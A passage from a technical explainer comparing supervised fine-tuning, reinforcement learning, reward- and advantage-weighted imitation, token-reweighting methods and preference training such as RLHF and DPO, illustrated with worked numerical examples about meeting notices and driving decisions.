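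Log-loss gives every token equal weight, which may explain one side result. On the image version of the card game, more supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at reading the cards. Chu and colleagues hypothesise that this happened because the demonstrations contain many more tokens of reasoning than tokens that name the cards.

### Whose samples, or whose score?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) came closer to separating the two differences. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks to measure forgetting. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models at different settings to compare each method's best trade-offs between new-task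 accuracy and forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with supervised fine-tuning had usually forgotten far more than those trained with reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence between the original and the retrained model, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. For the language models, it explained 71%.

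In the image task, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.3 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.6 for odd labels. With a reward for any even label, the policy gradient pushes "4" up by 0.18 and "8" up by 0.06, in proportion to their current probabilities. If the supervised label is "8", log-loss pushes "8" up by 0.9 and "4" down by 0.3. Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, but log-loss moves the network further than the task requires.

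Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which set of correct labels stayed closest to the original network and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends on whether the demonstrations resemble something the model might have produced, and log-loss does not in itself cause it. Training this way still requires a method for finding demonstrations that are both similar and correct.

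Another possible explanation, proposed by Lai and colleagues in 2025, is that reinforcement learning pushes down the probability of wrong answers, which log-loss never does directly. To test it, Shenfeld and colleagues compared training on the model's own samples with training on fixed data, each with and without negative multipliers. A version that used the model's own samples but gave correct answers a multiplier of 1 and wrong answers 0 also learned the new task with a small shift from the original model. This suggests that the small shift comes from using the model's own samples rather than from negative multipliers.

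The baseline identity makes this less surprising. Adding a constant to every multiplier does not change the average gradient on the model's own samples, so multipliers of 1 and 0 give the same average gradient as 0 and −1, or 1 − p and −p. The identity also helps explain a finding in Jiang and colleagues' survey that penalising wrong answers alone can match ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, these multipliers can still give different results, because each batch is small and developers often reuse it for several updates. The identity does not hold on samples the model did not generate, and there negative multipliers can make a real difference.

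In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training on a model's own samples can help. Their main case is training on people's choices between pairs of answers. One can fit the policy to those choices directly, or first train a reward model on them and then use reinforcement learning. The second method tends to work better, even though neither the reward model nor the policy's samples can add information about what people prefer.

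They prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. They also prove that adding the model's own samples to supervised fine-tuning as equally weighted negative examples leaves the average update unchanged, because the added term is a policy gradient with a constant reward, which averages to zero. The model's own samples therefore provide no training signal about the task unless some are scored differently from others.

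Swamy and colleagues prefer to explain the practical advantage of reinforcement learning by the fact that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. If the rule for judging is simpler than the policy for answering, a network may learn the rule more accurately from the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under some simple rule. In experiments on summarising text, they found evidence against several rival explanations, including one based solely on the computational benefits of on-policy sampling, though they say they cannot rule these out as contributing factors.

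The theorems describe where ideal training ends up under one shared objective, while the forgetting experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues examine which of many equally accurate policies real training reaches. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they may seem to. Sampling from the model can affect which of these policies training reaches without adding any information about the task.

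### Distillation on the learner's own text

*On-policy distillation* trains a model on its own samples without scoring the result. A small model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model gives its probability for every possible next token at each position. The small model then trains to reduce the divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. The method resembles DAgger, except that the teacher gives a full set of probabilities instead of a single corrected action.

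One common choice is KL(learner‖teacher). If each token counts only for its own divergence, the gradient is a policy gradient in which a token earns

ln π_teacher(a|s) − ln π(a|s)

Suppose the learner gives "Tuesday" and "Thursday" 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. "Tuesday" gets +0.68 and "Thursday" gets −3.9. Each token has its own multiplier, so the method does not have to infer from a final score which word was wrong. But the penalty depends on how improbable the word is under the teacher, not on how much harm the word would do. A harmless phrase is penalised as heavily as a wrong day with the same probability.

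It can also correct confident mistakes only weakly, as the policy gradient does. If the learner gives "Tuesday" a probability of only 0.001, the average push on that word is about 0.01. Reversing the divergence on the same text raises the push to 0.99, because the teacher's probabilities then weight each word. Who writes the text and whose probabilities weight the words are separate choices, and training the learner in its own situations requires only that the learner write the text.

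### Newer results

Several papers from 2026 try to keep the benefits of reinforcement learning while training on demonstrations. For models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the gap in generalization to the training data, and tries to close it by filtering the demonstrations. It also cites evidence that copying a stronger model's answers can improve reasoning more than reinforcement learning does in relatively small models. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the weight of each token, which the next section covers.

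Wen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on small Qwen3 models. The training set contained 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions by a much larger model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 22.0% to 24.2% with supervised fine-tuning and to 36.2% with GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2% with supervised fine-tuning but rose from 56.4% to 59.4% with GRPO. However, GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, from 9.6% to 5.6%.

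On problems from the 2023 AMC competition, GRPO raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 11.8% to 16.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 54.3% to 43.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, that share was 50.0%. Expected return does not reward solving a problem at least once across several attempts. If each answer is scored separately, a model can raise its average by becoming more reliable on some problems while losing the occasional success on others. The test has only a few dozen problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The multiple-choice format may also have contributed, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution.

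## Weighting demonstrations by reward

A developer who has both demonstrations and scores can combine them without letting the learner practise. The learner still trains on recorded decisions with log-loss, but each record gets a weight w that depends on how well it turned out:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ × [−ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ)]

The weight of nine on the red light in an earlier example was a guess. Here the reward supplies the weights.

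### Where the exponential weight comes from

Suppose the records come from a *data policy*, π_data, which might be one driver, a group of drivers or earlier versions of the learner. The aim is to do better than π_data without moving far from it, because the records contain little information about very different behaviour. In one situation, that means choosing π to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − β KL(π‖π_data)

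where A is the advantage relative to π_data and a larger β keeps the learner closer to the data. This is the usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models, with the data policy in place of the starting model. To solve it, define a new policy

π_new(a|s) = π_data(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives A = β(ln π_new − ln π_data + ln Z). When this replaces A in the objective, the ln π_data terms cancel and leave

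β ln Z(s) − β KL(π‖π_new)

Z(s) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_new.

A network could learn π_new by minimising its log-loss on actions drawn from π_new. The demonstrations were drawn from π_data, but weighting each action by exp(A/β)/Z makes an average over π_data equal to an average over π_new. Minimising the weighted log-loss on the demonstrations therefore fits the network to π_new.

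At β = 0.5, an example that scores 1 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0 in the same situation. At β = 5 the ratio is only 1.2, so training is close to plain cloning. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so only the best examples have much effect on training.

Weighting demonstrations by reward changes what the learner copies, but the fit still minimises KL(π_new‖π), the same direction of KL divergence as behavioural cloning. A learner that cannot represent the weighted demonstrations exactly therefore compromises in the same way. If swerving left and swerving right round an obstacle earn the same reward, a learner restricted to a single bell curve still averages the two and aims at the obstacle.

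### From returns to advantages

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used exponential weights to teach simulated robot arms. Each arm had to move its hand along a set path, which many combinations of joint commands can achieve, and the reward favoured commands that used little effort. The arm tried randomly varied commands, and each command's weight rose exponentially with its reward. Peters and Schaal then refitted the policy by weighted regression.

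Averaging two good commands can produce a bad one, as it does for the driver at the obstacle. Peters and Schaal avoided this by learning a separate simple controller for each small region of arm positions and speeds, where an average of good commands also works. After about two hours of practice, a three-joint arm's commands were almost identical to the calculated optimum. A seven-joint arm followed the path nearly as well after about six hours, but its commands were further from the optimum.

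Each command in that task had its own immediate reward. In a longer task, the return also depends on the situation in which the decision is made. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) therefore subtracts the situation's average return before taking the exponential. The table applies the weighting with and without this subtraction to the drive to the station, using β = 5 and a recorded driver who turns left at the first junction three times in four.

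| Decision | Return from there | Weight from return | Weight from advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the first junction | −10 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Right at the first junction | −16 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Either way round the park | −4 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

A choice at the park has no effect on the journey time, but weighting by return makes it count more than three times as much as the correct turn at the junction. Weighting by advantage removes this distortion. The ratio between left and right is 3.3 in both columns, so a learner with enough capacity would come to turn left with probability 0.91 under either method. Subtracting the average matters when the learner has too little capacity to fit both junctions well. Peng and colleagues call this subtraction crucial to their method's performance.

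Their method alternates between fitting a network to predict the average return and fitting the policy to the weighted records. It can also learn from a fixed dataset with no further practice. They report that in this setting it found better policies than most of the methods they compared it with.

Two practical changes affect how much each error counts. The final training formula omits the factor 1/Z(s), and this omission gives extra weight to situations where the recorded actions differ in value. In the example, the average weight is 1.11 at the first junction and 1 at the park. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because a few can become very large. With β = 0.5, a record with an advantage of 5 would count about 22,000 times as much as an average one. The cap keeps training stable, but actions that reach it get the same weight whether they are good or outstanding.

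Luck also distorts the weights. The derivation uses an action's average return, but a record contains only the return that followed on one occasion. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 1.9 with equal odds. The gamble earns slightly less on average, but at β = 0.5 its average weight is 23, compared with 7.4 for the safe action. Peng and colleagues mix predicted returns into their estimates to reduce noise, which should lessen this bias, and they found that raw returns did somewhat worse.

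### How good the action was, and how much a mistake would cost

The advantage of a demonstrated action measures how much better or worse it is than what the demonstrator usually does in that situation. This can differ completely from how important the decision was, although people often treat advantage as a measure of importance.

If the demonstrator always takes the same best action, that action's value equals the average value, so its advantage is zero. Its weight is then exp(0) = 1 at every junction and for every β, so advantage weighting becomes plain behavioural cloning. In the red-light example, the learner would still choose policy A, which errs at one light in ten.

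The result changes if the recorded drivers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one in ten drives through the red light, at a cost of 100, and one in ten gets each routine choice wrong, at a cost of 0.1. With β = 10, the weights are as follows:

| Recorded action | Advantage | Weight | Cost of a mistake there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at the light, as every driver does | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Makes the right routine choice, as every driver does | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
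| Brakes at the light, where one driver in ten does not | +10 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Drives through the light | −90 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Makes the right routine choice, where one driver in ten does not | +0.01 | 1.001 | 0.1 |

The new policy drives through the light about once in 200,000 times, while its error rate on routine choices falls only from 10% to 9.9%. Advantage weighting can therefore prioritise the more serious mistake, but only because the records include that mistake and its consequences.

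With a perfect demonstrator, a developer would have to weight each record by the cost of a mistake in that situation. The weighted log-loss is 9 × 0.01005 × 0.1 + 0.10536 × 100 = 10.5 for policy A and 0.195 for policy B, so the learner would now choose B. These losses are close to the expected costs of 10.0 and 0.19 because −ln π is nearly 1 − π when π is close to 1.

Setting these weights requires the value of driving through the light, which a careful driver's records do not contain. That value could come from a simulator, a rule written by the developer, other drivers' accidents or a method such as AggreVaTe, which tries the action and measures the result. Even with that value, a single weight per record cannot distinguish braking with the wipers on from driving through the light. The effect of the weights may also fade in a large network that fits all its records.

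Weighting cannot add an action that is missing from the data. If π_data(a|s) is zero, π_new(a|s) is also zero, however good the action would have been. If every recorded trip goes through the town centre, weighting the trips will not teach the learner to take the bypass.

### Few critical situations

*Offline reinforcement learning* goes beyond weighting by estimating action values from a fixed set of records and using them to choose actions, including combinations that no single demonstration contains. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) examines whether this can help even when the demonstrations are good.

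The analysis separates *critical states*, such as a narrow doorway where a robot has to take a specific action, from states where many actions are good enough. It finds that offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning if critical states are rare, with a density of order 1/H for any policy.

In the proof, the improvement comes from the ordinary situations, where offline reinforcement learning can settle quickly on any good-enough action while cloning has to reproduce the mixture of actions in the data. For example, if the demonstrator steps into a slow patch of carpet one time in ten, a perfect copy will do the same all the way down the corridor, while a learner with accurate action values can avoid the carpet every time. Both methods do equally well at the doorway.

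The proof assumes that the data cover every situation and analyses only one offline algorithm, although the paper conjectures that the argument applies more widely. Full coverage is a strong assumption. Without it, the learner has to guess the value of untried actions, and if it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it may pick the most overestimated one. The paper recommends considering offline reinforcement learning, even with expert or near-expert data, when there are few critical states or when the learner will start from different situations after deployment.

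### Keeping only the successes

The simplest weighting gives successful episodes a weight of 1 and failed ones a weight of 0. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

π_new(a|s) = π_data(a|s) × P(success|s,a) / P(success|s)

Filtering therefore favours an action according to how often it precedes success, regardless of how bad the failures are. Suppose one driver in ten drives through a red light, and a tenth of those drivers crash. If the developer keeps only the trips without a crash, the share that include a red-light violation falls only from 10% to 9.1%. If the developer trains the learner on the remaining trips and repeats the process with the learner's new trips, the share takes 23 rounds to fall below 1%.

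Exponential weights on single trips have the same problem, because a driver who got through safely has a normal return. The much larger correction in the previous table used the average reward lost by driving through, which has to be estimated from many trips.

Filtering out whole episodes also discards the good decisions in them. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) instead filters out parts of robot demonstrations. A network first identifies demonstrations whose actions, path or final position are inconsistent with the majority. GiB then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer, and removes those that differ most from the same subtask in the good demonstrations.

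For the simulated tests, Sojib and colleagues combined an expert's demonstrations with those of five people with no technical background. Policies trained on the beginners' demonstrations often never succeeded. For the tests on a physical robot, two of the researchers imitated common mistakes because collecting real ones could be dangerous. Sojib and colleagues report that policies performed significantly better with their filter than with unfiltered data or other filters.

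GiB does not use reward and assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. It can remove a beginner's fumble, but it could also remove an unusual recovery that saved the task. Kobayashi and Enomoto's wheelchair method had the same weakness.

### Labelling good and bad actions

A developer can label poor examples instead of discarding them. For example, they might train a language model on notices that begin with "accurate" or "inaccurate", using ordinary log-loss on both, and later prompt it only with "accurate". With unlimited data and capacity, this produces the same policy as filtering, because in both cases the model learns what the writers wrote when the notice was accurate. With limited data, the model can still learn grammar and the usual layout of a notice from the inaccurate notices.

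*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a robot at the company Physical Intelligence. The π∗0.6 model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. The robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes the task, and many more if it fails. A separate network learns to predict the remaining return. The change in this prediction over several steps, plus the reward received during them, estimates each action's advantage.

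The policy trains on all the data, with an extra line of text that reads "Advantage: positive" if the estimate is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. In use, the robot always receives the positive label. When fine-tuning on demonstrations of a particular task, Amin and colleagues labelled every action positive, which is the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The robot then practised, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it, and trained again on both the demonstrations and the practice. Amin and colleagues labelled all human corrections positive, assuming they were good.

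After practice, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate was about half as high. These gains combine the effects of the labels, the extra data and the human corrections. A test on T-shirts and shorts is more informative because it used no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot folded about 50% more items per hour.

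Amin and colleagues also tried to remove a specific error, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. They started each attempt with the shirt in a position that often caused this mistake and collected two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations. The final policy succeeded 97% of the time when a wrongly placed collar counted as a failure. The starting policy must have folded the shirt correctly at least sometimes, or there would have been no good attempts to label.

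On the T-shirt and shorts task, Amin and colleagues compared training with labels to advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO, using the same practice data. The policy trained with labels was much faster than the other two. The advantage-weighted policy had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, and neither alternative improved much on the model before practice. They had chosen labels partly because weighting makes little use of poor examples. The result supports that choice, but the advantage-weighted model also started from a version pre-trained without labels, so the training formula was not the only difference.

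A positive or negative label doesn't record how large the advantage was. A slow grasp and a dropped coffee filter can both be labelled negative, even though dropping the filter ruins the task. The policy learns which actions to prefer, but the label doesn't focus its limited capacity on avoiding the most damaging mistakes.

### Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

Many recent methods for language models also weight each token's log-loss, but most derive the weight from the model's predictions and use no information about reward. *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, weights each demonstrated token by π, the model's current probability for that token, and treats the weight as a constant when calculating the gradient. This cancels the implied reward of 1/π that appears when one rewrites supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient.

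The effect is easier to see from the identity

π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) = ∇π(a|s)

DFT follows the gradient of the probability itself, so it maximises the expected number of tokens that match the demonstration when the model chooses each token given the demonstrated text before it. Every match gets a reward of 1, whether the token is "begins" or "Tuesday". DFT is also the wheelchair rule with q = 0, far below the 0.8 that worked best in Kobayashi and Enomoto's test.

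InfoSFT, from Sabbaghi and colleagues, gives the most weight to tokens of medium probability. Their reasoning is that a demonstrated answer is only one of several that the expert might have given, so the model should match the expert's probability for it instead of pushing it towards 1. The ideal adjustment depends on the gap between the expert's probability and the model's. Since the expert's probability is usually unknown, they replace it with a constant, p̄, and give a token of probability q the weight

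q × [ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

with negative values set to zero. They use p̄ = 0.93, based on how confident models are in their own correct answers.

| Model's probability for the token | Plain fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

If the model is almost sure that the meeting is on Thursday and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.001, both methods give the correction almost no weight. InfoSFT gives over a hundred times as much weight to a choice between "begins" and "starts" at even odds. Such weights can protect the model from odd or faulty demonstrations, but they do not prioritise errors with serious consequences.

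Sabbaghi and colleagues compared the three methods on mathematics. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on MATH-500 after training on ordinary worked solutions. The last row shows accuracy on AMC competition problems after training on long reasoning from a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
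| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, long reasoning | 43.7% | 52.4% | 38.1% | 47.5% |

DFT did much better than plain fine-tuning only on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which was already fairly good at the task. The long reasoning used a format to which the Instruct model initially assigned a very low probability, including special markers around the reasoning. Plain fine-tuning taught the model this format, while DFT made the model worse. One pass of plain fine-tuning followed by one of InfoSFT reached 50.9% on AMC. On the 2024 AIME, that combination solved 15 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 13 for two passes of plain fine-tuning, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

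### Weights that change as the model learns

With DFT, a token that becomes more probable gets a larger weight, which makes it more probable still. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where this leads. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the model's new probabilities are proportional to its old ones multiplied by the frequencies in the data. After k rounds,

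π_k(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × π_data(a|s)ᵏ

Suppose writers use "begins" 60% of the time and "starts" 40%, and the model initially finds them equally likely. After ten rounds, the odds in favour of "begins" are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. In the limit, the model always chooses the most common token.

DFT tends to eliminate rare errors that plain fine-tuning would copy, such as a wrong day in one notice in a hundred. But it also removes harmless variety, and if most writers make the same mistake, DFT makes that mistake certain. The loss of variety appeared in Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model was much more accurate on single answers after DFT than after plain fine-tuning, but it solved slightly fewer problems at least once in eight attempts (83.2% compared with 84.4%).

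*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The target is then fixed at the data's frequencies multiplied by the original model's probabilities, so it does not sharpen with each round. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the original model already found plausible does less damage to what it knows, but this does not fully explain their results. In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions and averaged its accuracy on three medical benchmarks. Plain fine-tuning scored 33.4%, and weighting the tokens with the frozen model scored 35.8%. Training only on the half of the tokens that the frozen model found most likely scored 30.6%, compared with 35.7% for the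 least likely half. Many of the likely tokens were probably too easy to teach the model anything, so the benefit of weighting cannot come simply from favouring plausible tokens.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists some methods that keep only the tokens with the highest loss and others that keep only the most probable ones. According to the survey, neither probability nor loss alone can reliably distinguish a difficult reasoning step from a faulty token. Remix had the same problem with poor robot demonstrations.

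*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit shared by all these weights. If the training text says "Thursday" by mistake, a weight of zero makes training ignore that word, but no positive weight can push the model away from it. The paper's alternative is to fine-tune the model normally, then adjust the strength of each learned change, or reverse it, to make the model's predictions more confident. On three Qwen models, average mathematics scores were 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points higher than with DFT. However, the paper's analysis of a simple two-answer case shows that the adjustment helps only if the model already favours the right answer, and strengthens the error if it favours the wrong one.

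### Bringing the outcome back in

A few methods use information about the result. Yu and colleagues mention one that weights whole answers exponentially by their reward, and another that changes parts of the text to find which tokens are critical.

Hu and colleagues show the correct answer to a frozen copy of the original model, and use its probability for each token of the demonstrated solution as the weight. By Bayes' rule, this weight is

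π₀(token | question, text so far) × P₀(answer | text including the token) / P₀(answer | text so far)

where P₀ is the original model's probability for the correct answer. If a step raises the chance of that answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its weight triples. If the chance stays at 0.2, as it might after a choice between "begins" and "starts", the weight does not change. For programming tasks, they give the frozen model a short description of the algorithm instead of a full solution, which would reveal the exact tokens. They report better results than plain fine-tuning and other token weights in their main tests on mathematics and programming.

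This weight reflects how much the demonstrated token helps, as estimated using the original model, not how much harm a different token would do. An essential step can also have a low weight if the original model assigns it a low probability, because the ratio multiplies that probability. For example, a step that has a probability of 0.001 and makes the correct answer three times as likely has a weight of only 0.003.

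## Weighting by human approval

No formula measures how good a summary is, so a developer who wants to weight errors by their importance needs another source for the weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) got them from people's choices between summaries. They objected that supervised fine-tuning maximises likelihood, which is the same as minimising log-loss, and that this objective does not distinguish making up a fact from choosing a different synonym.

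Log-loss can even encourage a model to make up facts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an article about the same work, warns that a model trained to predict what a person would write might make up facts when it is unsure. The training summaries came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a one-line summary. These writers know things that their posts leave out. Suppose half of them mention their age in the summary when it isn't in the post. A model that copied them perfectly would also give an age half the time, and would have to guess it. If the model always left the age out, it would give half the recorded summaries a probability of zero.

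*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives a similar example. A model should know that half of people believe a certain misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the Reddit summaries. They then showed raters a post with two summaries and asked which was better. A reward model, which reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number r, learned to predict these choices by minimising

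−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If the two summaries have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers each one is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

This is log-loss again, with the rater's choice in place of the demonstrator's action, so the best predictions match the raters' frequencies. If a share p of raters prefer one text to another and d is the gap between the scores, the derivative of the average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. Training therefore settles at

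d = ln [p/(1 − p)]

The table applies this to pairs of meeting notices that are equally good except that one has a flaw.

| Flaw | Raters who prefer the other notice | Penalty in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts" instead of "begins" | 50% | 0 |
| A clumsy sentence | 90% | 2.20 |
| The wrong day, when raters know the right one | 95% | 2.94 |
| The wrong day, when one rater in ten checks and the rest choose at random | 55% | 0.20 |

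Training on comparisons removes the penalty that log-loss gives a harmless synonym. But the penalty for any other error depends on how consistently raters reject it. A rater who finds a sentence slightly clumsy makes the same choice as one who finds it unbearable. An error that raters rarely notice gets almost no penalty, however much harm it does. If every rater rejects a flaw, the formula gives an infinite penalty, so the size of the penalty in practice depends on when training stops.

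Real summaries differ in several ways, and a single comparison doesn't show which difference decided the preference. Over many pairs, the training effects on a harmless choice, such as which verb to use, cancel out, while the effects on a choice that matters, such as which day to name, add up. The same happens when a whole answer gets a single score.

To check whether their reward models had picked up such details, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version about 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model preferred the original about 97% of the time. When an edit made the summary better but also shorter, the model preferred the edited version about 63% of the time, compared with 76% for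 people. The model had thus learned from comparisons of whole summaries to penalise a serious factual error, but also to penalise brevity more than people did.

To train the summariser, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO with one score per summary. The total reward for a summary y of a post x was

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the supervised model. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the second term is β times the KL divergence from π₀, so the ideal result is again π₀ reweighted by exp(r/β). Suppose the supervised model writes "Tuesday" and "Thursday" equally often and the wrong day has a penalty of 2.94. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes "Tuesday" 95% of the time, and with β = 0.5 it does so 99.7% of the time. Its choice between "begins" and "starts" stays exactly as it was. Imitation therefore still sets the model's habits wherever raters have no preference.

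### What changed in the summaries

In 2020, raters compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. This was evidence that the training objective could matter more than model size.

Raters also marked summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, coverage (including the post's important points), accuracy (stating only what the post supports) and coherence (being easy to read). A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback received the top overall mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by the people who posted. The feedback models also did better than the supervised ones on the other three marks, especially coverage.

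The summaries improved most by leaving out fewer important points, although the argument for the method had started from the problem of models making up facts. Some of this improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead.

The comparison also involved unequal human effort. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written, while the feedback models also had a large set of new human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues did not test what the same effort would have achieved if people had spent it writing better demonstrations. Their results show that training on human approval worked better than imitating the available demonstrations, but not that it would work better than imitating the best ones people could write.

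### Preferences without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons in a single step. It starts from the ideal policy for reward with a KL penalty, which is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another. What remains is an implicit reward that depends only on the two policies:

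r̂(y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Putting this into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, −ln σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Each update then moves the policy along

β σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) × [∇ln π(y⁺|x) − ∇ln π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front is a weight, which is large when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5β. If the preferred answer's implicit reward rises 2 points above the other's, the weight falls to 0.12β. If it drops 2 points below the other's, the weight rises to 0.88β.

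Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate. The weight shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair of answers correctly. Without it, training keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero for as long as it runs.

Suppose two notices are identical except that one ends in "Tuesday" and the other in "Thursday", and the rater prefers "Tuesday". The gradients from the shared words cancel. The remaining gradient raises the logit for "Tuesday" by the weight and lowers the logit for "Thursday" by the same amount, whatever probabilities the model currently gives them. DPO can therefore correct the confident mistakes that the policy gradient hardly changes, because someone has supplied the right word in the pair.

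The supervised model still limits how far the correction goes. Suppose 95% of raters prefer "Tuesday" and β = 1. If π₀ gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5, DPO's ideal policy gives it 0.95. If π₀ gives it only 0.001, the ideal policy gives it about 0.02. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would give "Tuesday" a probability close to 1 in both cases.

A pair that differs in the day and a pair that differs in a clumsy phrase both start with a weight of 0.5β, regardless of how severe the error is. Their weights later differ only according to how consistently raters judged each kind of error. DPO therefore has the same penalties as the reward model in the table. It also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it may miss errors that the model begins to make only during training. Rafailov and colleagues still report that DPO matched or improved on PPO-based RLHF in their tests on models of up to 6 billion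 parameters.

### Marking the error itself

A rater who chooses between two long answers usually knows what was wrong with the worse one, but the choice doesn't record it. Raters can provide this information by editing the answer, highlighting the faulty words or rating each step of the reasoning.

An edit shows both the error and its correction. If a rater changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in a notice, DPO can use the original and edited versions as a pair, and most of the update falls on the day. The updates on the words after the day cancel only partly, because the text before them differs. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited notice makes less use of the correction, because it gives the corrected word the same weight as every word the rater left unchanged. Weighting edits by their length would not fix this, because correcting a day takes one word and smoothing a clumsy paragraph might take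 fifty.

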